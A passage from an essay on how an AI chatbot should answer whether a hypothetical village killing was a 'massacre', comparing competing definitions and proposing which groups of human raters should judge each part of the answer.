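| Indepaz | Someone intentionally kills three or more defenceless people at the same time and place and in the same way | Yes, because of the nine men with tied hands |
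| Jacques Semelin, a sociologist | A usually collective action aims to destroy non-combatants | It depends on who the dead were |
| Amnesty International | A government orders, or is complicit in, unlawful killings of people for their beliefs, ethnicity or similar reasons | It depends on the motive and the orders |

The killing meets the first two definitions even if every victim was a fighter. The chatbot can say so without deciding whether the southern or the northern account is true. If the north had bombed the village from the air, the first definition would not apply, because Dwyer and Ryan require the killers to be present. They expect this requirement to annoy some people, and some contributors to their book do call bombings massacres.

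The chatbot could also avoid the word and describe only what the soldiers did. Mediators in Nicaragua did something similar at the first meeting, where both sides agreed to stop "offensive military action". Lederach told Mehuron that not calling this a ceasefire let the talks move on to other matters. But the user has asked about the word, and a substitute can be partisan too. Duque's government chose "collective homicides", while the UN human rights office counted 66 "massacres" in Colombia in 2020, according to UN News' *UN documents 375 killings in Colombia in 2020, urges Government action* (2020).

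A company will get better judgments if it asks raters about separate parts of the answer instead of asking whether the whole is balanced.

| Part of the answer | Raters fit to judge it | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 deaths and the tied hands | Third-party raters who have the investigators' report | Whether the answer matches the report |
| Whether the dead were farmers or fighters | Third-party raters, with information from in-country raters | Whether the answer presents the evidence and says that the question is unresolved |
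| Local words, such as an army nickname for the operation | In-country raters from both sides, and diaspora raters who follow local news | Whether the answer explains what people there understand by them |
| The south's reasons for saying "massacre" | Southern in-country and diaspora raters | Whether they recognise their own view |
| The northern government's position | State-aligned northern raters | Whether the answer states the official position correctly |
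| Other northern views | Northern in-country and diaspora raters who can answer without fear | Whether the answer treats the government as speaking for every northerner |
| Whether the killing meets a stated definition | Third-party raters | Whether each condition in the definition holds |
| Missing information | Raters from both sides, including people who fled the village | Whether the answer leaves out an important fact, which third-party raters then verify |

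State-aligned raters have the narrowest role. They can correct a misquoted official statement, but their approval is poor evidence that the statement is true. In-country raters may know more about the dead than anyone else, but their accounts serve more as evidence than as a final judgment. Diaspora raters can judge whether an answer represents their own view, but they can't assume that people still in the country share it.

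Separating the parts also lets the chatbot use more than one of Fisher and colleagues' techniques. Their sample decision tree assigns one technique to a whole question, but this question needs several. To avoid false balance, the chatbot should state the number of dead and the tied hands directly. It can give both accounts of who the dead were and set out the competing definitions of "massacre". If it uses the word itself, it should say which definition it means.

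Description can never be fully separated from judgment, because a word like "massacre" both describes a killing and condemns it. "Defenceless" also mixes the two, to a lesser degree, and even the order of a list of accurate facts can favour one side. Raters from both sides should therefore also read the whole answer and explain any objection.

No group of raters can settle which definition is correct, because each serves a purpose and people can reasonably disagree about how much that purpose matters. The company has to choose one and publish it with its reasons. It should do so before anyone applies the definition to this village, and then check that the chatbot uses the same definition when southern soldiers are the killers.
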